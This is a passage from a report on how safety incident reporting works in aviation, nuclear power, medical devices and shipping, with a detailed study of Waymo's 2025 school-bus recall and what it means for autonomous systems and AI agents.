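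On 10 March 2019 the same fault struck an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The crew switched off the motor but couldn't raise the nose by hand at that speed. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March. In November 2020 a directive let the MAX fly again in the US. It required new training and software that compares readings from both sensors and pushes the nose down only once for each event.

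The designer's reporting failed too. In 2017 Boeing engineers discovered that an alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, because the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing decided that this was not a safety problem, scheduled the repair for a later update, and told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash. A working alert might have led Lion Air's mechanics to the faulty sensor, though it might not have prevented either accident.

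More reports from pilots would therefore have added little after November. The FAA already knew about the fault, much as it had known about the confusing terminology before 1974, and had estimated its risk. But it misjudged what pilots could do, and nobody had decided in advance what level of risk or kind of evidence would be enough to ground the aircraft.

### When the witness is not on board

A drone's pilot, standing on the ground or sitting at a screen, may see the camera's view and the battery level but not a helicopter passing just behind the drone. The helicopter's crew may see a small object for a second and have little chance of judging its size or distance. The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, but some of these objects may be birds or balloons, and it is often impossible to check.

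The mandatory reporting rule for small commercial drones covers little of this. Pilots must tell the FAA within 10 days about a serious injury, any loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. The rule does not require them to report a near miss that causes no such harm, even if the drone passes five metres from a helicopter.

NASA's system can take such a report, and NASA added a form for drone crews in 2021. It also publishes a newsletter for them, which had about 685 email subscribers in 2023, compared with 33,200 for its main newsletter. Many drone users have no background in aviation and may not know that the system exists. The FAA's protection also matters less to a hobbyist, who has no pilot's licence to lose, though the FAA can still fine hobbyists.

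Most drones that have to be registered in the US must now broadcast an identification number and their position. This lets a witness report more than the drone's appearance, and it could help an investigator find the drone's flight log. The log would show the drone's path and the commands it received. Comparing that path with the helicopter's track would show how close they came, even if neither pilot saw the whole event. The same approach would help with a delivery robot or a driverless car, provided someone independent can obtain both records before the company deletes its own.

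### What carries over to new autonomous systems

Aviation's reporting worked under unusually good conditions, and other changes also helped to make flying safer. After Flight 514, the FAA required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* credits this equipment and its successor with helping to cut the rate of such crashes from one in three million flights to less than one in 20 million. NASA acknowledges in its newsletter that nobody can know how many accidents its reporting system has prevented. So a country that copied only the reporting system shouldn't expect to match aviation's safety record.

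| Condition | Driverless cars | Crewless ships | Surgical robots | AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporters have a professional licence to protect | Rarely | Often | Yes | Rarely |
| A few companies design most systems | Yes | Not yet clear | Yes | For models, not for the agents built on them |
| Designs change slowly | No | Hardware yes, software less so | Mostly | No |
| A trusted body receives reports | No | In some countries | In some countries | No |

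The FAA's promise of leniency matters to pilots who report problems because the agency can take away their licence. A clerk who supervises a payment agent has no such licence and is more likely to fear her manager than a regulator, so her protection would have to come from her employer or from employment law. Pilots also have a strong reason to want faults fixed because they share the danger with their passengers, which a remote supervisor of a self-driving car does not. Proposals for a safe harbour for AI firms would give companies similar protection, but that alone wouldn't protect the clerk.

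Few companies design aircraft, so one alert can reach the company responsible for thousands of them. The same is true of robotaxis and partly true of AI agents, since a small number of companies make the leading models. But thousands of other firms connect those models to tools and write the models' instructions, so a report about an agent may need to go to two or three companies, and the person making it will seldom know which.

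Slow design change is the hardest condition to reproduce. An airliner's design stays in service for decades, so a report is still useful after a month of analysis. A robot company might replace its software twice in that month. Fast updates also have an advantage, because a company can fix every robot overnight, whereas the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded in the US for 20 months. To use this advantage, the company needs reports within days, each recorded with the exact software version. It also has to test the fix as carefully as it would with more time, which the pressure to update quickly makes less likely.

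A trusted receiver is much easier to create. NASA already runs a similar service for US railways under agreements between the rail regulator and individual companies, and expects about 4,000 reports a year. A comparable body for driverless cars or AI agents would need engineers who can read system logs, and legal authority to request those logs before removing the reporter's identity. It would cost a few million dollars a year, which is little by the standards of either industry. It would also need some power that NASA's system lacks, such as the right to demand a written answer to each alert within 30 days, because in both 1974 and 2018 the FAA had the information but did too little with it.

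## Lessons from nuclear power, medical devices and shipping

The clearest warning before the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island stayed inside the company that had designed the reactor, so it never reached the regulator.

### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost part of the water supply that removes heat from its reactor. Pressure in the reactor's own cooling water rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out, as it should. The valve then stuck open, and the reactor began to lose cooling water.

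The operators misread the leak because the stuck valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system with steam at the top. They used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the reactor had. As steam escaped, the pressure fell until water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the boiling pushed water up into the tank. The gauge showed a rising level while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned never to let the tank fill, so they turned off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. After about 20 minutes, they realised that the valve was stuck open, and they closed a second valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and it suffered no damage.

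Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) had designed the reactor. Joseph Kelly, a B&W engineer who looked into the event, wrote to several managers in November 1977 proposing that operators keep the pumps on until they were sure the reactor had enough water. He got one reply, from someone who had misunderstood him. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who ran the company's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote a stronger memo warning that the same mistake at full power could well have damaged the fuel.

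Dunn's proposed instruction then went to the department that dealt with customers. A manager there worried that operators who left the pumps on might overfill the system and damage it. His concern was reasonable, and in August he asked another department to address it. Nobody had resolved it by the following March, and B&W had not sent the instruction to its customers.

Other people had noticed parts of the same problem. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at B&W plants, but the company hadn't told its customers. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had worked out on paper that the level gauge could mislead operators. B&W received his report in April 1978, took nine months to respond and never passed on his concern. James Creswell, an inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had pressed his worries about Davis-Besse within the agency for over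 a year before he got a meeting with two of its commissioners on 22 March 1979.

Six days later, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost the same water supply. The relief valve stuck open, the level in the tank rose, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. This reactor was running at nearly full power, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed the second valve. About half the core melted. By summer, newspapers were reporting that B&W's analyses could have prevented the accident or made it much less severe if the company had passed them on in time. NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* was part of the agency's response.

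A relief valve had stuck open at Three Mile Island a year before the accident. The plant responded to that near miss by adding an indicator light to the control room, but didn't check that the fix worked. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, so on the day of the accident it indicated to the operators that the valve had closed when it hadn't.

It is also unclear how much a letter from B&W would have helped. At Three Mile Island, analysts with no nuclear background screened reports from other plants and sent summaries to the staff they thought should see them, which sometimes took several months. The person who reviewed the summaries for the training department often took several months more. Operators had one two-hour class a year on events at other plants. A letter sent in August 1978 could easily have still been waiting for review at the time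 of the accident in March 1979. An urgent instruction to change the emergency procedure would have had a better chance of reaching operators in time than a summary of an event in Ohio.

### How the nuclear industry circulates experience

After the accident the NRC set up an office to analyse operating data, with Michelson as its first director, and required each plant to have a procedure for telling its operators about experience outside the plant. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). All companies that run US nuclear plants belong to it.

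Plants send INPO reports of equipment failures and other events, including many that the NRC doesn't require. INPO's staff screen these reports, along with those that plants file with the NRC and some from abroad. They ask whether the event was serious or could have been, and whether it could happen at another plant. Most reports go into a database that engineers at any member plant can search, for example before they replace a type of pump. INPO turns a few into event reports, which it grades by importance and sends to every member. Reports with the top grades include recommendations, and plants have to tell INPO what they did about them. INPO sent out a report of the highest grade on 15 March 2011, four days after the earthquake that led to the Fukushima accident, and told US plants to check their equipment for floods, fires and loss of power.

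Each plant also has its own staff who read incoming reports and decide which ones apply to the plant. This step failed at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes staff from other plants to spend a couple of weeks at the site. Among many other things, the team checks whether the plant has carried out the recommendations.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't fine a plant or shut it down. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why operators listen to it anyway. The title refers to the industry's belief, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, that another accident anywhere could close every plant. INPO grades each plant after a visit, and chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

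Even so, peer pressure had limits. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty, and early in 1988 INPO's president sent a damning assessment to the owner's board. The company's president and chief executive both left soon afterwards. Rees concluded that INPO depended on the backing of a regulator with powers it lacked.

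Davis-Besse is a later example of a plant where operating experience arrived but had too little effect. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The industry had known about this kind of corrosion since the 1980s, and the NRC had warned every plant about it. Managers had put off inspections and repairs that would have revealed the hole, and neither the NRC nor INPO had stopped them.

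The other drawback of INPO's method is secrecy. INPO doesn't publish its grades or event reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold the reports INPO gave it voluntarily. Plants are probably more candid as a result, but the people who live near them can't see what INPO found.

Makers of driverless cars have some of the same shared interest, since one company's crash can turn the public against all of them. But a robotaxi company that describes its mistakes might lose customers to a competitor, a risk that most US utilities didn't face in 1979 because they had local monopolies.

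### What the FDA requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reporting rules for manufacturers. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. It has 30 days to report, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

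Hospitals have ten working days to report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, although doctors, nurses and patients can do so voluntarily. Unusually, the law requires manufacturers to report some near misses, but they are seldom present when these happen and find out only if someone at the hospital chooses to tell them.

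### Fourteen years of surgical robots

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, searched more than 2.9 million MAUDE records from 2000 to 2013 for reports about surgical robots. Much of the useful information was in free text, so they wrote software to pick out the type of operation, what went wrong and what the surgical team did, and checked its results by hand. They found 10,624 events, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Manufacturers and distributors sent about 98% of the reports.

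Surgeons in the US performed about 1.75 million robotic operations over the same period, which gives roughly six reported events per 1,000 operations. The researchers treat this rate as a minimum. Studies by individual hospitals had found malfunctions in 3% of operations on average, compared with 0.46% in MAUDE. If the hospitals' figure held nationally, about one malfunction in six was reported to the FDA. Some of the unreported malfunctions were probably too minor for the law to require a report.

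Annual reports of events in robotic surgery rose about 32-fold after 2006, while operations rose tenfold. In 2013 there were about 1,000 reported events per 100,000 operations, nearly twice the earlier average. But injuries and deaths stayed at around 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 onwards. The manufacturer changed its reporting practice in 2012, mainly for broken instrument cables, and in early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest both may have increased reporting.

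Burnt or broken pieces of surgical robots' instruments fell into the patient in 1,557 cases, and instruments sparked or had damaged covers in 1,111. System errors and video problems made up only 7.4% of reports but accounted for 59% of the cases in which surgeons gave up on the robot and finished the operation another way. A designer would rank these faults low by number of reports, but much higher after also considering what the surgeons had to do.

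The reports give much less information about causes. Reported deaths were about nine times as frequent in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in the more common specialties, but these operations are harder, and surgeons used the robot for them less often. Of the 86 deaths the researchers reviewed by hand, reporters attributed half to the inherent risks of surgery and gave no usable cause for nearly a third.

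### When the device works and the answer is wrong

A surgeon can see that a piece of an instrument has broken off, but a wrong answer from an AI device may look exactly like a right one. If software misses a small tumour on a scan, the patient goes home, and the cancer may be found a year later at another hospital, where staff have little reason to think of the software.

AHRQ PSNet's *More than algorithms* (2023) summarises a study in which David Lyell and colleagues read 266 MAUDE reports from 2015 to 2021 about devices that use machine learning. Problems with input data, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% of events arose from how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm. The algorithm's judgement was seldom the reported problem. That may be because the algorithms are good, or because people notice a bad image much more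 easily than a bad judgement.

Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on devices in a set of 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. This doesn't show that they are worse than the others, because the counts aren't adjusted for how much each product was used. A system for sending patients' alarms to hospital staff had only two reports, but both were about failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

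Many reports also lacked basic facts. None included the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% left out whether the reporter was a health professional. These are serious gaps for a device whose accuracy depends on which patients it is used on and who uses it. The glucose monitor's maker sometimes tried repeatedly to reach a user and got no answer. MAUDE misses incidents and contains data that analysts can't compare, even though most of its reports are mandatory. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, blame voluntary reporting for these same problems in US healthcare.

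MAUDE classifies each report as a malfunction, an injury or a death, and these categories fit AI poorly. Both deaths in the sample were of people who used the glucose monitor, and neither family suggested that it was to blame. In another case, a patient developed severe chest pain after the analysis of a heart scan gave a falsely reassuring result. The company reported an injury, but later found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake, not the software.

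More detailed codes exist for the type of problem. The international scheme that *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* applied to MAUDE has 27 top-level categories, including one for software, and it has codes for incorrect results. But a reporter can choose one of those codes only after finding out that a result was incorrect, and some outputs can't be judged incorrect from a single patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, because one in five patients with that estimate should be healthy.

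Suppose a diagnostic device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. The device is clearly wrong, since about 80 should have it. But a doctor who has seen only five of these patients, two of them ill, can't be sure, because a result that low would occur about 6% of the time even if the 80% figure were right. Each doctor sees a few puzzling cases but no obvious malfunction. A form about a single patient can't reveal the error, so someone has to compare the device's predictions for many doctors' patients with the eventual diagnoses. The same is true of a device that works well on average but badly for one group of patients.

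Doctors may also stop using a device that doesn't help them. They are unlikely to report this, because nothing broke and nobody was hurt, so the device's record shows no problem.

A low number of reports is weak evidence that an AI device is safe. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* looked at 691 devices and found adverse event reports for only 36, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. Companies had recalled about 40 of the devices (5.8%), so at least four recalled devices had no adverse event report. Their makers probably learned of the fault in some other way.

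### Monitoring performance instead of waiting for reports

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to a device's training data or to where and on whom hospitals use it. Manufacturers would also check whether the device gives similar answers for similar patients. Labels would say which patients the device was tested on, so that hospitals with different patients would know to be careful. These measures would reveal some problems that MAUDE can't. But the manufacturer, which knows what its software predicted, needs the hospital's diagnoses to tell whether the predictions were right. Quarterly reports would be of limited use unless hospitals shared those diagnoses.

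The FDA has moved toward monitoring AI devices after release, though mostly by recommendation. Its draft guidance of January 2025 encouraged manufacturers to include a plan for such monitoring in their applications to sell a device. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure performance in use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. It can order manufacturers to study certain higher-risk devices after release, and it lets them get approval for some software changes in advance. Neither the draft guidance nor the request for comments requires manufacturers to compare a device's predictions with patients' diagnoses.

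### Confidential reporting at sea

British law requires ships to report accidents and serious incidents, but near misses may fall below the legal threshold. Seafarers can report them to CHIRP, a UK charity that runs confidential reporting programmes for aviation and shipping. CHIRP's staff look into a report and publish an account that doesn't identify the reporter or the vessel. Like NASA, CHIRP can't order anyone to make changes.

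*Accident and near-miss reporting*, from IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers and scientists, explains that people who operate autonomous vessels can use the same scheme, though many apparently don't know this. Two IMarEST groups planned to add a section on near-miss reporting to the code of practice that responsible British operators follow. Captain Jeff Parfitt, then CHIRP's maritime director, said companies were not always willing to declare near misses or even actual incidents, which is a reason to let individuals report for themselves.

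CHIRP accepts a report only if the incident involves a human element. This excludes few incidents on crewed ships, since someone on board has usually done something or failed to act. Suppose a crewless survey boat passes ten metres from a wooden fishing boat because its radar software filtered out the weak echo. The fishing skipper wasn't at fault, and the supervisor ashore saw an empty screen. If CHIRP counted only mistakes by people at sea, it would have to reject the skipper's report. If it also counted the engineer's choice of filter setting, or the decision to let one supervisor watch six boats, nearly every incident would qualify. The broader reading seems better for autonomous vessels, because designers can act on those decisions.

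The skipper might not know whom to blame anyway. According to IMarEST, many uncrewed vessels go to sea without others knowing that they are there or where they are going.

### A code that ships can use before the rules are final

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships. The code is voluntary and took effect on 1 July. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard, so it would not apply to the small survey boat. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* adds that the code covers both remotely operated and autonomous ships, even with crew on board. A master remains responsible for the ship at all times but may be ashore.

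The IMO plans to learn from the voluntary code before making one compulsory. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments will develop the compulsory code in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. In the meantime, countries will send in data on how the voluntary code works in practice, as part of an "experience-building phase".

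This is a sensible way to regulate a technology without a service record, but the IMO hasn't yet decided what data to collect. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that governments agreed to the phase but ran out of time to discuss its framework. They will discuss it in December 2026, along with a reporting template and a design for the database. Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry group One Sea wants standardised data and strict deadlines. Several delegations called the 2032 date unrealistic and suggested 2036.

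Ships can already operate under the code. Unless their owners keep good records now, the first months of experience may be hard to compare with later experience. These records matter because governments have left difficult questions to this phase, including how people and automation should work together and what training remote crews need.

Accident data alone won't answer these questions in time. Suppose 20 autonomous ships operate for two years without losing a ship. By the rule of three, their true loss rate could still be as high as 3 in 40 ship-years, or 7.5% a year. The world's merchant fleet loses well under one ship in 1,000 a year. The template therefore needs to cover hours at sea and near misses, such as lost connections and late takeovers by the shore crew.

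South Korea suggested copying the experience-building phase of the IMO's ballast water rules, which require ships to treat the water they carry for stability before discharging it. During that phase, the IMO told governments not to penalise a ship merely because its treated water failed the standard, provided the owner had installed approved equipment and used it properly. Owners could therefore share bad results without fear of a fine. Similar protection would help with autonomous ships, whose owners may otherwise report only the voyages that went well.

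### The systems compared

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues list what the designer of a reporting system must specify: which events count, what a report contains, who reports, by when, who receives and uses the information, and what penalties or protections apply. The cases since 1974 suggest that the designer should also specify who must act on a report. B&W's engineers told the right company about Davis-Besse, but nobody there was responsible for deciding by a fixed date whether to warn the plants.

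| System | Who reports | To whom | Protection | Who must act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation (NASA's system) | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others | NASA | NASA removes names; the FAA waives penalties for many honest mistakes | Nobody, though the FAA can order changes |
| Nuclear, mandatory | The company that runs the plant | NRC | The law forbids retaliation against staff who raise safety concerns | The plant; the NRC can order others to act too |
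| Nuclear, industry scheme | Member plants | INPO, which alerts other plants | INPO keeps reports from the public | Every plant that a top-grade recommendation applies to |
| Medical devices, manufacturers | Manufacturers and importers | FDA | A report is not an admission of fault | The manufacturer; the FDA can order a recall |
| Medical devices, hospitals | Hospitals; staff and patients if they choose | Manufacturer, FDA or both | Private litigants generally can't use hospitals' reports in court | The manufacturer, once it knows |
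| Shipping (CHIRP) | Seafarers and others in the industry, including operators of autonomous vessels | CHIRP | CHIRP removes the names of people and vessels | Nobody |
| Autonomous ships (IMO's planned phase) | Governments, probably using data from shipowners | IMO | Undecided | Governments, when they write the compulsory code |

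## From a report to a design change

Once a report reaches the designer, the designer has to judge how serious the problem is, find out what happened, change something and check that the change worked. A useful report can be wasted at any of these steps.

### The designer's steps

A company with hundreds of reports should start with the incidents that could plausibly have ended worst. One report of a robot that rolled off a kerb in front of a cyclist matters more than 40 reports of scratched car doors, even if the cyclist swerved in time.

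An engineer then tries to reproduce the event. This is often possible for a robot if the company has the recording and the exact software version. It is harder for an AI agent, which may respond differently each time to the same request. If an agent makes a mistake once in 50 attempts, an engineer who tries 20 times has a 67% chance of missing it and may close the report as a one-off. By the rule of three, the engineer needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake.

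Investigators tend to stop at the first plausible cause, especially if it is operator error, which requires no change to the design. Software that has learned from examples may have no faulty line of code to find. Engineers can instead change one part of the input at a time, for example by removing the flashing lights from a recording to see whether the robot still stops. If it drives on, the lights affect its decision, but other things may too.

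The designer can respond by changing the software, restricting where or when the system runs, or giving operators new instructions. A restriction is usually the quickest response and makes a good stopgap. New instructions are easy to issue but depend on operators following them under pressure.

Before releasing new software, engineers replay old scenes to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. They can find only the side effects they think to look for, and they have little time to think when a fix is urgent. They then release the software gradually, so that a bad fix reaches few vehicles. During the rollout, the old and new versions run side by side, so engineers can learn little about the fix from a new report unless it includes the software version.

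Finally, the company has to tell the reporter what it did and watch for the fault to return. Both steps are easy to skip because the engineers have moved on to other problems. The reporter is also well placed to notice if the fix didn't work.

### School buses in Austin

American school buses have flashing red lights and an arm with a stop sign that swings out while children get on or off. On most roads, traffic in both directions must stop until the driver retracts the arm.

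Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that this change made the older feature activate when it shouldn't. A car would stop or slow for a school bus, the feature would treat the car as blocking the bus, and the car would drive past while the stop arm was still out. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September.

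On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around the front of a stopped bus, close to children getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency judged it likely that similar incidents had happened before (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

The Atlanta case also led the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to review footage from its buses, which have cameras to catch cars that pass them illegally. The district's assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that no bus driver had reported a Waymo. The cameras had recorded 19 violations by Waymo vehicles between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Tickets go to a car's registered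 owner, so Waymo, the designer, also learned of a fault from each ticket.

Waymo's engineers had found the cause in October while investigating a rise in these events. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it that software updates were in place, but the rollout began only that day and took until 17 November.

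The district's lawyers replied on 20 November in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They put the rate at 1.5 violations a week and said that five had happened after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined.

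Those five violations didn't show that the fix had failed. The last recorded one was on 14 November, while the rollout was still under way, so some or all of the cars may have had the old software. Waymo could have settled the question by telling the district which version each car was running. But it had told the district that the updates were in place, so the lawyers had good reason to think the updates weren't working.

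On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at those times, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 1 December, another Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. This was the first publicly known violation in Austin after the rollout finished.

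The next day Waymo's safety board decided to issue a recall, which the company filed on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. A recall is a legal report of a safety defect and its remedy, and no car had to go back to a garage because Waymo had already installed the new software. The recall covered only one defect. Waymo linked 12 tickets to it and said that no collisions had resulted. The district had recorded 19 violations using cameras, which record illegal passes whatever the cause, so at least seven either had another cause or resulted from the defect without Waymo making the connection.

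School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one new violation that happened quite differently. On 12 January a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November fix was meant to keep the software from moving a stopped car out of the bus's way on its own, so it wouldn't have helped when a remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

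The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026 and later added an incident from 25 March. It expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which would put its final report in early 2027. It can recommend changes but can't order them.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. As of late November, NHTSA was still examining whether the fix was adequate.

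### How long to watch after a fix

A fault that happened 1.5 times a week will sometimes disappear for a while by luck. If violations happen independently at a rate of r per school week, the chance of none in t school weeks is e^(−rt). At the old rate, the chance of none in two school weeks is about 5% (e^(−3)).

| True rate after the fix | Chance of two clear school weeks | Clear school weeks needed to rule it out |
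| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged (1.5 a week) | 5% | 2 |
| Halved (0.75 a week) | 22% | 4 |
| Cut by nine tenths (0.15 a week) | 74% | 20 |

Two weeks without a recurrence are therefore decent evidence that the fix had some effect, but weak evidence that the effect was large enough. The last column applies the rule of three.

A clear week is evidence that the fix worked only if school buses were running. Austin seems to have had two clear weeks after the rollout, from 17 to 30 November, but schools close for most or all of the second, which was Thanksgiving week. That leaves about one school week, which had a 22% chance of being clear even if the fix had done nothing. Before the violation on 1 December, Waymo therefore had little evidence from Austin's roads that the fix worked.

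The next two months were also inconclusive. The period from the end of the rollout to mid-January had about six school weeks, excluding holidays. At the old rate there would have been about nine violations, and the district counted five. Even if the fix had done nothing, there was about a 12% chance of counting five or fewer, so it might have removed much of the problem or none of it.

Waymo's statement about citations is stronger evidence, if it is complete. Austin had roughly 20 school weeks from the end of March to early November. No citations in that time would suggest that Waymo had cut the rate by at least about 90%, provided the district kept its cameras running and reviewed the footage as before. But not every violation leads to a citation. Waymo's first known case didn't, and a city without cameras on its buses may issue few. Waymo had also made further changes since November, so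 a good record now wouldn't show that it had adequately fixed the recalled software at the time.

NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the fix is also hard to interpret. If there were 20 incidents in the nine school weeks before the rollout ended and 30 in the 30 school weeks after, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate fell by more than half. But if the agency's count stopped in mid-January, a majority after the fix would mean that the rate had risen. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an article on a website that covers AI failures. Most violations in the Austin district's public count came before the fix, so NHTSA must know of many others, perhaps from Waymo's records.

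Dividing by the number of stopped buses the cars met would be better still. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for every vehicle (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It also asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident and which software version the car was running. With those answers, NHTSA could compare one version with the next even while the fleet was growing.

The same number is needed to test Waymo's claim that its cars treat school buses better than human drivers do. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis*, the company's chief safety officer credited the district with reducing human violations from more than 10,000 a year. Over about 36 school weeks, 10,000 a year is about 280 a week, or 185 for each Waymo violation before the fix. Waymo's cars would have been better than human drivers only if they made up more than about one in 185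 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Human drivers do pass stopped buses, as five did in the incident on 12 January. But Waymo could correct its whole fleet within two weeks, so doing no worse than people is a low standard for deciding when a fix is finished.

### Indicators that test the safety argument

Waymo's recall report describes the fault as a single defect with a single remedy. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is designed to help companies draw a broader lesson from such a fault. A company that follows it writes a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the product is safe enough for a stated use. The company attaches measurements called safety performance indicators to the claims in that argument and sets a threshold for each. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is false or the evidence no longer supports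 it, even if nobody was hurt. The company then has to correct the argument as well as the software.

The claims in this table are invented, but the events are from Austin:

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A car that stops for a school bus waits until the arm retracts | Passes per 100,000 stopped buses met | Repeated violations from September 2025 |
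| Remote assistants recognise active bus signals | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions | The answer on 12 January 2026 |
| Updates don't make cars worse around school buses | Change in passes from one version to the next | The release of 20 August 2025 |

In the safety case, the November bug and the January violation both count against the general claim that Waymo's cars obey school bus signals, although an engineer looking only for the bug might treat the violation as unrelated. Someone then has to ask what else the claim depends on, such as how remote assistants are trained or how the question on their screen is worded.

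Field evidence can disprove a claim that a failure is rare much faster than it can support one. Suppose a company claims that its cars pass no more than one in 100,000 stopped buses, and the cars encounter 5,000 stopped buses a week. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence would take 300,000 encounters without a pass, or more than a year. But if the claim were true, two passes in one week would happen only about once in 800 weeks, so one such week would be enough to reject it.

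A company can also decide in advance what it will do when an indicator crosses its threshold. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, asks what criteria a company should use to stand down when its software demonstrably breaks the rules of the road. He notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars instead. Waymo has restricted its service over other faults. It changed its operations in April 2026 as an interim remedy for a fault on flooded roads, and NHTSA records that it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix for cars entering construction zones. The district's request was expensive because it would have taken away about eight hours of service each school day, including the busy commuting hours. But refusing made sense only if Waymo was confident in a fix that it had barely been able to check. A rule written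 beforehand might have restricted driving on bus routes until Austin had gone four school weeks without an incident.

Engineers can attach indicators only to claims they thought to write down, and a company that sets its own thresholds and does its own counting can be too lenient with itself. UL 4600 doesn't set the thresholds, and US federal law doesn't require carmakers to follow the standard.

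### Changes approved in advance

US carmakers don't need NHTSA's approval before releasing an update. Waymo could therefore install both the faulty August software and the November fix without approval, and NHTSA examined them afterwards. A significant change to a medical device, by contrast, may need a new FDA review. This gives patients an independent check, but it can delay a repair.

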